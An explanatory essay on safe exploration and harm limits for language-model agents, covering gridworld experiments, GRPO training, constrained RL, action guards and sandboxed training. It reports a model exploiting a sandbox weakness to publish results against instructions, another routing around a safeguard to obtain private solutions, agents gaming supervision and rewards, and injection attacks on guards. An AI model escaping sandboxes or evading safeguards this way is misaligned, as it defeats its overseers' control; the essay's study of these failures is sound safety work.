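The result is better when the mentor's behaviour follows a rule of a learnable kind. Suppose a driving instructor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, which the agent doesn't know. Once the agent has learned that the instructor brakes at 20 metres but not at 21, it only needs to ask about distances in between. An opponent could keep choosing distances inside the remaining gap, but such cases become rare if the distances come from a reasonably spread-out distribution. For rules that are learnable in this sense, Plaut and colleagues give an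 algorithm whose rate of asking approaches zero as the number of steps grows, as does the difference between the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's.

The agent has to know in advance what kind of rule the mentor follows, and it can inherit the mentor's mistakes. Local generalization is also a strong assumption near a cliff edge, where a few centimetres can make a safe step fatal, unless the agent represents the safe and fatal positions as far apart.

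## Does a language model still need to make dangerous mistakes in order to learn?

Rainbow, one of the agents that Leike and colleagues trained in 2017, entered the water in Island Navigation more than 100 times because it had no other way to learn that water was harmful. A language model starts with more knowledge because, before it takes its first action, it is pretrained to predict a vast amount of text, including text about water, stoves, electrical outlets and tigers. In principle, pretraining could teach it about dangers without exposing it to them, like the book about tigers in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

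### Crossing the island without practice

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the 2017 gridworlds to text and tested language models on them. The model receives a grid of characters and a prompt with instructions that it is the letter A and can move up, down, left or right. The prompt contains no mention of a goal, reward or danger. At each of up to 50 steps, the model writes out some reasoning and picks a move.

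They ran four models zero-shot, without training on these worlds. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3, one of which reasons at length before it answers. In Island Navigation, their average scores ranged from 43.7 to 46.0, against an estimated maximum of about 45. A score of 46 means reaching the goal in four steps. Falling into the water would have forfeited the goal's 50 points, so a single fall in a batch of 20 episodes would have raised the standard deviation of the scores to about 10. It stayed below 2 in every batch, so probably none of the 400 episodes ended in the water.

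Memory may explain part of this. The gridworlds had been public since 2017, so the models' training text may well include descriptions of them, or even the maps. Çağatan and Zhao withheld the task description partly for this reason, but a model could still recognise a map. The same models did badly in several of the other gridworlds, which makes it less likely that they had memorised the whole set, but they may still have memorised this one. Letters such as G for goal and L for lava also give hints that a real hazard might not.

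Having information about a danger doesn't always help a model avoid it. In the gridworld for distribution shift, GPT-5-mini correctly took L to mean lava and still averaged a score of −34.1. In one failed episode, the model wrote that it was below the gap beside the lava when it was still below the lava, and it moved up. If a success scores about 40 and a failure about −55, as in the two episodes that the paper shows, the model failed nearly four times in five. These accidents came from misreading the map, so more information about lava would not have prevented them.

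### How a language model explores during training

None of those tests involved learning. To train a language model with RL, developers often use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The algorithm gives the model the same task several times from the same starting situation. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and a program scores each one. GRPO then compares each score with the others in the group. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, write the resulting "advantage" of a rollout as

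A = (r − m) / (s + ε),

where r is the rollout's reward, m is the group's average reward, s is its standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. A penalty like the one that Ziegler and colleagues used keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

A language model explores because it picks each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it gives the possible words, so two rollouts of the same task can differ. Unlike epsilon-greedy exploration and R-max, GRPO has no rule that makes the model try unfamiliar actions. A model that gives almost no probability to touching an electrical outlet will almost never touch one, which is an advantage over both older methods. But it will also almost never try a useful action that it gives almost no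 probability. If the model has a one in 1,000 chance of taking a safe route on each rollout, only about one in 250 groups of four rollouts will include that route.

### How drowning can earn a positive score

Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO with groups of four to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The three smallest never reliably learned to cross the island. They headed for the water instead, apparently mistaking it for the goal because both end the episode.

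The arithmetic of GRPO encouraged this. Before training, the models averaged between −2 and −8 in Island Navigation, which suggests that entering the water cost them only the steps they took to get there. A model that wandered for all 50 steps scored −50. Suppose two rollouts in a group end in the water after two and five steps, and two wander until time runs out:

- the rewards are −2, −5, −50 and −50
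- the average is −26.75 and the standard deviation is about 23.3
- the advantages are +1.06, +0.93, −1.00 and −1.00.

Training therefore makes both drownings more likely. If one of the wanderers had reached the goal in four steps and scored 46, its advantage would have been +1.44, and the advantages of the two drownings would have been +0.02 and −0.07. One success would remove nearly all the reinforcement for drowning, but the model has to find the goal first.

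One of the three training runs with the 14-billion-parameter model did find it and reached a score of about 45. Çağatan and Zhao are cautious about crediting the model's size because the result wasn't stable across runs.

They attribute the failures in training to "initial competence", meaning that the model reads the grid well enough to go straight for the nearest reward and so never looks for a better one. This explanation fits Island Navigation poorly. In their own tests, all four models performed near the floor before training, and a model that mistakes water for the goal isn't competent at reading the grid. The reward was also at fault, since a penalty of just 50 points for entering the water would have made drowning score worse than wandering.

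The models did better in the lava world, where all four sizes learned to reach the goal, but they still seem to have learned by entering the lava. Their average scores before training were −52 or lower, and wandering alone can't lose more than 50 points, so they must have been entering the lava. Two of the models averaged exactly −52 in every batch, which suggests that they walked straight into it each time. Each update used four rollouts from each of 16 starting situations, so the first update alone may have included dozens of rollouts that ended in lava.

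### When the safe route earns less

The Absent Supervisor world has a short route across a punishment square and a longer route around it. Crossing the square always subtracts 30 points from the hidden measure of what the designers want, but it subtracts 30 points from the visible reward only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of all episodes. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports that the short route earns 47 points of visible reward without a supervisor and 17 with one, and always scores 17 on the hidden measure. The longer route always scores 41 on both measures.

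In the zero-shot tests, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden measure. An agent that always took the shortcut would average 32 and 17, so GPT-5-mini seems to have taken it nearly every time, supervised or not. Çağatan and Zhao call this specification gaming, but the label is doubtful because the prompt gave the model no goal and no reward to game. A person given the same unexplained map might also have cut across the square.

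Training does supply a reward. The table shows what GRPO makes of three kinds of group, using Gallego's totals.

| Group of four rollouts | Visible rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor; three shortcuts, one safe route | 47, 47, 47, 41 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Supervisor present; three shortcuts, one safe route | 17, 17, 17, 41 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Four shortcuts, with or without a supervisor | all equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

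The last row shows how a model can get stuck in an early habit. Once every rollout takes the shortcut, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison, even when a supervisor is present and the safe route would earn 24 points more. Exploration would help in that case, but not without a supervisor, because the safe route then earns less visible reward and GRPO would make the model less likely to take it again.

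A model that discovers more can learn to take the safe route mainly when a supervisor is present, as the largest model probably did. Çağatan and Zhao report that after training, the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on visible reward and 10 on the hidden measure in two of three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. An agent that always takes the shortcut can't score above 17 on the hidden measure, so the larger model must have used the safe route in roughly a third of episodes or more. Taking the shortcut in every unsupervised episode would produce the 15-point gap between its two scores. Taking the safe route only under supervision is the best policy for the reward the model received, and this gridworld was designed to detect that behaviour.

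Boat Race has a similar flaw. The agent is supposed to complete laps of a small track. It earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow clockwise and loses 1 point per move. An agent can enter an arrow every second move either by lapping the track or by stepping on and off a single arrow, so both earn 25 points in 50 moves. All four trained models learned to step back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models never having sampled a full lap, but a full lap would have earned them no more.

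Withholding the task description also made Boat Race harder. When the researchers told the Qwen3 model without extended reasoning to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. The version with extended reasoning scored 48.4 without that instruction, so a capable enough model can infer the task from the grid. Still, some behaviour that looks unsafe in these tests comes from a wrong guess about an unstated goal.

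### Why more randomness did not help

Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways of getting the models to explore more. One prompt asked the model to think about places it had not visited and to question the obvious move. In Absent Supervisor, this delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference, and neither did GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual actions taken from the same situation. They also added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for choosing words more randomly. A small bonus didn't fix the bad policies, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

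*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible reason for the last failure, which is that different words often lead to the same outcome. An agent that operates a phone may tap one button in 16 slightly different places and learn nothing about the menu next to it. In the paper's method, the model first writes a short strategy with more randomness in its word choices, then chooses an action with less. During training, the model is also given some strategies that failed earlier and has to propose something different. On phone tasks that were not part of training, this raised the success rate from 21.9% with ordinary GRPO to 36.7%.

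In a coding experiment by Szot and colleagues, ordinary RL mostly made a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. The original model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. After ordinary RL, the best-performing version solved 64% on a single attempt. When training used varied strategies, the figure was 73%. Varying strategies barely helped a model with 600 million parameters, which could solve hardly any of the problems. The researchers measured task success, not harm. More purposeful exploration may also revive the 2016 paper's worry about coherent but mistaken plans.

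Ye and colleagues measured exploration separately from task success. They placed agents in three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) with no task and up to 100 steps to look around. They listed the places, objects and possible actions that a good explorer should discover in each world, and measured the share that each agent found. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% on average, and 18.8% after GRPO training on tasks alone. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, found 89.5%, so not all language models explore too little.

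Ye and colleagues added one rollout rewarded for exploration to the training for every five task rollouts. This raised Qwen3-4B's average success from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when it could explore before receiving its task. In failed attempts, agents with only task training repeated an action 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error. Agents that also had exploration training repeated an action 24.9% of the time and recovered from about a fifth of their errors. An agent that can drop a failing plan is probably safer too, although the researchers didn't test that.

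### Rules learned from a few warnings

Gallego asked how many mistakes a language model must make to learn if it is told when it has made one. The model first reads a description of how a gridworld works, but not of what is dangerous in it. It then writes a complete plan of moves, which a program carries out. For each move that is unsafe by a hidden measure, the model receives a one-bit warning that the move was dangerous, without the reason or the size of the harm. After three episodes, the model reviews what happened and rewrites a short list of rules for the next three. Its weights never change, so it carries forward only this list.

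In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 received three warnings in the first three episodes of Absent Supervisor and none in the next six. In a world where pushing a box into a corner does permanent damage, it received two warnings and then none. It had written a rule that entering the box's square from the north is dangerous and from the west is safe. Learning this from two warnings takes a lot of prior knowledge about how boxes move. Gallego claims that standard RL would need thousands of training steps to do the same, but didn't run that comparison.

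The model still had to make the unsafe moves before it received the warnings. This matters more in the text versions of the gridworlds that Gallego also built. In one, an agent migrates a database and can save time by replacing the whole schema, which irreversibly destroys data. Agents that received warnings had stopped doing this by the final round, while agents without warnings did it in every episode of that round. In a real migration, however, the data would already be lost when the first warning arrived.

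Gallego compared the method with three baselines. One agent had a fixed instruction to navigate efficiently, and another was also asked to reason step by step. Neither reliably avoided the dangers. The third, called Reward-Only, reviewed its episodes and rewrote its rules but received no warnings. In Boat Race, it began with safe laps and a hidden score of 20, but within two rounds it was going the wrong way and scoring −10. Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. But Reward-Only agents read "No safety warnings" after every episode, including the dangerous ones. This line misinformed them, and a fairer baseline would have left it out.

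Some of Gallego's results are also weaker than the text suggests. The text gives Claude a hidden score of 41 in Absent Supervisor, but the results table shows that this was the highest of three runs, with a median of 25 and a low of 17. False alarms on half of all safe steps lowered the average hidden score by 15% across the five worlds, and by 59% in Absent Supervisor. Gallego didn't test missed dangers, which are probably worse, since a model can't form a rule about harm that nobody reports.

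A rule can also produce the right behaviour for a poor reason. In one world, a button disables the mechanism that lets people interrupt the agent. The model learned to avoid the button because "Cell B is a dangerous hazard", but that rule would not stop it from disabling the mechanism another way.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer discoveries?

Prior knowledge prevents some of the mistakes an agent would otherwise make while learning. The larger models did not need to fall into the water, and Claude needed only a few warnings instead of the many accidents earlier agents needed. Prior knowledge helps less when the danger is unfamiliar. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) chose puzzles whose written states a language model predicts worse than random guessing would. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, solved only 16% of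 small Rubik's cubes scrambled with three turns.

Their solution reintroduces a learner that starts with no knowledge. A network with about 10,000 parameters, far too small to handle language, learns each puzzle from scratch by trial and error. A program turns its best games into text, a language model learns to imitate them, and RL then improves the language model further. Averaged over all the puzzles, this raised a three-billion-parameter model's score from 0.18 to 0.86, compared with 0.38 for RL alone. The small network could fail as often as necessary because mistakes in a puzzle do no harm. For an unfamiliar task with real hazards, someone would have to build a simulator first.

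The evidence only partly supports the opposite reading, that prior knowledge hides the problem because a model settles early on a familiar plan and never discovers a safer one. Experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Szot and colleagues support the idea that models settle early. Training on tasks alone narrows what small models try, and ordinary RL rarely takes a model beyond what it could already do. There is much less evidence that this keeps models from discovering safer plans. In Boat Race, and in Absent Supervisor when the supervisor is absent, the safe policy would have earned no extra reward even if the model had found it. Those failures come from a faulty objective, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated as a separate problem. The remaining evidence comes from models of at most 14 billion parameters on maps with four possible moves.

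Pretraining also can't supply facts about the particular system an agent works in. A model may know from its training text that deleting a live database does great harm, but not which of a company's two databases is live. It has to find out, preferably by reading a configuration file rather than by trial and error. An exploration phase before the task, like the one Ye and colleagues tested, gives an agent time to do this. However, their reward counts every discovery equally, whether the agent makes it by looking at something or by changing it. To make such exploration safe, a designer would also have to count harm against the agent, as constrained RL does.

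## Can the harms be listed in advance?

Safety Gym scores a robot by measuring its distance from the centre of each danger zone. This measurement doesn't require any information about the robot's task, its earlier movements or its owner's wishes, because none of them changes where the zones are.

A command line has no equivalent of this distance. The same command to delete everything in the current folder is useful if the folder holds temporary files and ruinous if it holds the only copy of a company's accounts. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its models took more initiative than the user intended. In one, a model misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a remote repository. Others involved uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and trying to migrate a database in live use. Programmers delete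 branches, upload files and migrate databases every day, so the type of action alone doesn't show that these were mistakes.

*ToolSafe* (2026) defines an action's safety in terms of the action itself, everything the agent has done and seen so far, and the user's request. A guard may also need the tool's description.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a version of this difficulty in its discussion of side effects. A robot could break a vase, but it could also damage an electrical socket or a wall, and penalising every such kind of damage may not be feasible. One way around this is to collect human judgments about examples and train a model to extend them to new cases.

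### A cost learned from human judgments

The main attempt to apply constrained RL to language models, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), works this way. It addresses a weakness in ordinary human feedback, which asks people for a single preference between two replies. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, and a single preference can't record both.

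The researchers therefore collected the two judgments separately. Seventy crowdworkers, selected from about 200 candidates, first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation and self-harm. A reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The crowdworkers then ranked replies to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall preference.

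A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings. A cost model was trained on the harmlessness rankings and on the safe and unsafe labels, which fix the zero point of its scale. The cost model's scores convert to probabilities in the same way as those of Christiano and colleagues' reward model. A reply that scores 2 has an 88% chance of being judged more harmful than a borderline reply, which scores 0, and a reply that scores −3 has about a 5% chance.

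Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to score zero or less on their cost model. RL has no straightforward way to guarantee this for every reply, so they limited the average score instead and enforced the limit with an adjustable multiplier, as Ray and colleagues had done in Safety Gym. They set the limit at −3 in the last two of three training rounds. A model could meet that limit with 95 replies that score −3.5 and five that score 6.5, which on the cost model's scale means almost certainly harmful.

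Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. From the second round on, they added questions that researchers had written to provoke harmful replies. On the evaluation questions, the share of replies that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Judging by the human ratings, people would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues then tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the middle values did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

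These are large improvements, but the researchers wrote the evaluation questions partly around the same 14 categories, so the results provide little evidence about harms outside the list. The cost model's accuracy in classifying replies as safe or unsafe also fell, from 96% in the first round to about 85% in the next two, when the questions included deliberate attacks.

The more serious limit for agents is that Safe RLHF judges single replies to single questions. A crowdworker can usually tell from the text whether a reply is hateful or explains how to commit a crime, but the text of a deletion command doesn't show what it will delete. Harmful replies also do little damage during training because they reach only the people and programs that score them, whereas an agent's command may do its damage before anyone scores it.

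### From replies to actions

Several later methods used different mathematics but still scored text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to satisfy the limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while a trained model generates text, without retraining it.

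A model can refuse a harmful request in words and still attempt the forbidden tool call. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of six leading models in six regulated fields, found 219 such cases even when the models had extra safety instructions.

Other researchers have since applied separate rewards and costs to actions. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds the multiplier to GRPO. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar method for robots and estimates the costs in a learned world model.

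In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried constrained GRPO on an agent that acts as a general practitioner. The agent can question and examine a simulated patient, order tests, diagnose, prescribe treatment or refer the patient to a specialist. The 2,428 cases come from real medical records. One constraint limits how often the agent treats patients who need a specialist, and another limits unnecessary referrals.

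A fixed penalty can fail to prevent missed referrals. If a correct diagnosis earns 10 points, a missed referral loses 6 and a referral earns nothing, the agent raises its expected score by keeping a high-risk patient whenever it is more than 60% sure of the diagnosis. Constrained GRPO can increase the penalty until keeping such patients no longer raises the score. It did better than RL without constraints, but Chen and colleagues judged the result far from clinically acceptable. Models without this training also did badly. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of the necessary referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed 40.3%, but it sent away 71.8% of the patients it should have treated.

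Senior physicians had checked whether each patient in this experiment needed a referral, so a program could score the agent's decision exactly. The difficulty therefore did not come from an incomplete list of harms. In ordinary practice, a doctor has no such verified answer when deciding whether to refer a patient.

A second model can judge each action before the agent carries it out when no answer key exists. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to do this using groups of matched examples. Each group contains an unsafe action and two safe alternatives that follow the same history. In one alternative the agent refuses, and in the other it notices the risk and continues safely. The group also includes a harmless task with the same tools, so the small model can't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

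StepGuard classified 95.7% of individual actions correctly on one benchmark and 73.8% on another. In two test environments where outsiders tried to hijack an agent, it reduced successful attacks by 77.3% on average, while the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. An earlier version blocked too many safe actions, which the researchers corrected by changing the training. A guard like this extends human judgments to situations nobody listed, but it makes too many mistakes for a designer to treat its output as a true measure of harm.

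### The model that posted its results in public

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a failure that the company's tests had not caught, involving a general-purpose model it had built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Only a limited group inside the company could use the model, and OpenAI monitored that use.

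In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to report results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results to a public code repository. A sandbox was supposed to prevent access to outside systems, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and made the submission.

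OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure seems to have done little damage and may have helped the other contestants, but OpenAI couldn't undo it, just as it couldn't have undone a leak of a customer's private data.

The existing evaluations had missed this behaviour partly because earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. In the speedrun, they gave up on the public submission. The new model kept trying, which is a form of exploration because it can learn something about the obstacle from each failed attempt. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long rollouts, which short tests would be unlikely to reveal.

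After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

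OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of them in the several weeks since. These results are encouraging but hard to assess, because OpenAI gives no counts and the model doesn't always behave the same way when a situation is replayed.

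The low-severity cases also show that harm is awkward to score. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out and never ran. A cost function that counts only damage would score this attempt as zero, even though the same command could cause damage if it ran.

### When every step looks acceptable

Many safety controls for AI assistants check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and requiring the user's approval for sensitive ones. OpenAI describes a second incident in which such checks were not enough. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. After a safeguard blocked its first attempt, the model pursued the same goal through steps designed to avoid the safeguard. OpenAI argues that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable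 even though nobody would approve the outcome.

The problem can arise even when an agent isn't trying to evade anything. An office agent might read a confidential sales file, summarise it for a manager, and later copy its notes to a page that outside partners can read. As an employee's assistant, the agent is allowed to open the file and update the page, so a reviewer can see the disclosure only by connecting the two actions.

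Saunders and colleagues' Blocker avoided this difficulty because it only had to recognise immediate danger. Constrained RL does add up harm over a whole episode, but it relies on the score given to each step, so a harmful episode totals zero if every step scores zero.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, try to improve both the scores and the total. Their system scores each tool call using fixed rules that check for things like passwords, personal data and outside destinations, and a language model that reads the call in context. The scores of all the steps count toward one shared budget. If the budget is 10, three steps that score 4 each would all pass a limit of 5 per step, but the third would bring the total to 12 and exceed the budget.

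The system also applies a risk-sensitive criterion, one of the six approaches to safe exploration in the 2016 paper. Before the agent acts, the system samples several possible results of the action to estimate its worst likely costs, giving more weight to worse outcomes. It then compares those costs, rather than the average cost, with the remaining budget.

With the Llama3-70B model, this reduced the success rate of attacks placed directly in the agent's instructions from 87.75% to 43.50%, and of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 45.50% to 13.95%. In these tests outsiders attack the agent, whereas no one was attacking OpenAI's model. The shared budget should also work better for risks that build up gradually than for a sequence like the office agent's, where the language model has to recognise the connection before any risk can be added to the total.

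Even after an agent has finished, it is hard to judge whether its whole sequence of actions was safe. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes ATBench as a benchmark that includes risks that emerge over several steps. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 classified 65.9% of ATBench's sequences correctly and StepGuard 71.2%. StepGuard may have had an advantage, because its training data used ATBench's types of tool and risk. A monitor with error rates like these can help a person decide which sessions to inspect, but it can't provide a reliable measure of harm for training.

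### What a fixed set of tests can't cover

OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Test conditions never perfectly match real use, so a company should combine tests with limited release, close monitoring, and the ability to pause or withdraw a model.

The reasoning holds up, although OpenAI has an interest in the conclusion because it supports the gradual releases that the company already favours. A test based on how earlier models failed can miss the failures of a model that persists for an hour longer. A new evaluation based on an incident can catch the next failure of that kind, but only after the first one has happened. The constrained agents in Safety Gym had the same weakness, since they had to enter danger zones to learn about them. Limited access reduces the damage from the first failure.

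The incident is weaker evidence that nobody can list harms in advance. OpenAI had identified unauthorised disclosure as something to prevent, since it had told the model to report only internally and had set up the sandbox to block outside access. In its tests, the company failed to anticipate how long the model would keep trying and where it would find a weakness.

### The case for broad categories

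A designer may not need to foresee every accident if most serious ones involve deletion, disclosure, spending or unauthorised access. Amodei and colleagues made a similar argument about side effects, which may vary less than the tasks do. For example, neither a painting robot nor a cleaning robot should knock over furniture.

Some limits of this kind don't require anyone to recognise harm. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete records, whatever it is trying to do, and a payment system can refuse any purchase above $100. Progent, a system that Pan and colleagues review, lets developers restrict an agent to the tool calls its task needs. For a small task, such restrictions can be strict without hindering the agent. But an agent cleaning up a database needs permission to delete data.

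Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses broad categories for such cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each tool call before it runs. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic has made auto mode the default on several of its plans.

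gu-log (2026), a technology blog, summarises the rules. There are more than 20 by default, in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, crossing the boundary of trusted systems, and bypassing review or affecting other people. At first the agent trusts only the code repository it is working in, and users can add other systems. Exceptions allow routine actions, such as installing software that the project already lists. The categories are fixed in advance, but the user supplies some of the context that determines what falls into them.

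According to Anthropic's figures in the same summary, a quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls. A second check cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine out of 52 real examples. At the 0.4% rate, a session with 200 harmless tool calls would have a 55% chance of at least one wrong block if errors were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that the agent looks for another approach after a block, and that the system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

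Fifty-two examples are too few for a precise estimate, but they support a limited version of the argument. Broad categories can prevent many serious accidents without a complete list, because the designer then has to recognise harm rather than foresee every form of it. Recognition still fails often enough that strict limits on permissions are safer wherever the task allows them.

The categories also leave out harms from bad decisions that the agent is authorised to make. When the agent in Chen and colleagues' study treats a patient who needs a specialist, it doesn't delete or disclose anything, exceed its spending limit or enter a forbidden system. Prescribing treatment is part of its job, and recognising the mistake requires enough medical knowledge to see that this patient needed a referral.

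## How did simulators give way to sandboxes?

An agent that deletes a database during training does no harm if the database is simulated or a spare copy. A simulator computes what an action would do without carrying it out. A sandbox carries out the action on a real computer and relies on barriers to contain the effects.

A simulator of a robot arm with one joint stores the joint's angle and speed as numbers. If the policy applies a torque of 10 newton-metres to an arm whose moment of inertia, or resistance to turning, is 2 kg m², the simulator computes an acceleration of 10/2 = 5 radians per second squared. For a time step of a hundredth of a second, it adds 0.05 radians per second to the stored speed. If the arm then hits a mug, the simulator changes the numbers that describe the mug.

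A coding agent usually works in a container, a group of programs with their own files and their own view of the network. The container shares the core of the host computer's operating system. When the agent runs a command to delete a folder, the operating system deletes it. The developer loses nothing, because the folder was a copy and the container keeps the command from reaching the original.

| | Simulated robot arm | Coding agent in a container |
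|---|---|---|
| What is real | Only the computer that runs the simulator | The operating system, the programs and the files |
| What a reset restores | Everything, because the simulator reloads its starting numbers | Everything inside the container, but nothing that has left it |
| What can leak | Very little, because the policy can only choose torques | Files, passwords, network requests and programs that the agent wrote |
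| What happens if the boundary fails | Usually a spoiled training run | The agent's commands act on systems that other people use |

The difference is partly one of degree, because a simulator is also software on a real computer and can have bugs. Amodei and colleagues mention that an agent could in principle run its own code from inside Super Mario. But a policy that can only press buttons or set torques would need a very unusual bug to do that, whereas a coding agent routinely writes and runs programs.

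In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed simulators for safe exploration and sandboxes for protecting the reward signal from reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues listed sandboxes with formal verification as a form of careful engineering, which they did not expect to catch every bug. Treating the two problems separately suited the robots they had in mind, which could do physical damage while the program that scored them ran somewhere else. A language-model agent needs a sandbox both to limit damage and to protect its reward signal, since the same computer may hold the files it could damage, the tests that score it and a connection to outside systems.

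### From web pages to virtual machines

The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* traces OpenAI's route to this kind of training. The company released a training environment called Universe in 2016 and published *World of Bits*, a paper about agents that operate web pages, in 2017. The paper concluded that a large gap remained between its agents and people. In July 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer. Casey Chu, one of its developers, said the codename for the computer-use part was "World of Bits 2".

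The earlier agents started from scratch, but ChatGPT agent started from a pretrained language model. Another developer, Issa Fulford, said that a model must be able to complete tasks at a basic level before RL can begin. The team then gives it tools and difficult tasks without telling it which tool to use when, and rewards it for the result. Chu described this as locking the model in a room to experiment. He guessed that the computing used in training had grown about 100,000-fold since 2017.

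Sandboxes suit this work because software is easy to copy. A developer can start a thousand copies of an operating system in minutes, and each copy behaves like the original. Roboticists have good reason to use simulators because a thousand real robot arms cost a thousand times as much as one. An imitation of an operating system accurate enough to train a coding agent would be nearly as complicated as the real one. Using a sandbox therefore avoids much of the difficulty of transferring a policy from a simulator to a real machine, but the developer has to contain real software instead.

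### Inside a training environment

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained two small language models on 2,392 command-line tasks, each in its own container. One task might be to repair a program that crashes whenever it reads a date.

The task consists of a written instruction and some files, including the broken program. The training software starts a fresh container with these files in it. Some developers add a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system, so that a fault in the container doesn't immediately expose the host.

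The agent here uses a command line, and each command's output becomes part of the text the model reads next. Before RL, Zhang and colleagues trained their models on 50,000 example sessions, in which command output made up about 45% of the text.

Network rules determine which addresses the container can reach. Repairing the program shouldn't require network access, but another task might require a download. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes network controls for the company's riskier workloads, designed so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

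When the agent finishes, a grader checks the result. Zhang and colleagues used graders that return only pass or fail. For the date task, the grader would run the repaired program on some test dates. If the agent had also deleted an unrelated folder, that would be a side effect in the sense used in "Concrete Problems", but it wouldn't change the grade unless someone had written a test for it.

Finally, the training software discards the container. GRPO depends on identical starting copies, so the reset is part of the learning method as well as a precaution. Zhang and colleagues used 16 rollouts for each task. With a robot in a workshop, someone would have to put everything back 16 times, which is the work Eysenbach and colleagues tried to reduce with their reset policy.

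Even this modest experiment involved a lot of trial and error. Training lasted 135 steps with a batch size of 32. If the batch size counts tasks, each step used 512 rollouts and the whole run used 69,120. OpenAI worked on a far larger scale with ChatGPT agent. According to The Decoder, it could train the agent on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once.

At that scale, very rare failures become routine. If 200,000 machines each completed ten rollouts a day, and one rollout in a million got past a barrier, that would happen twice a day on average.

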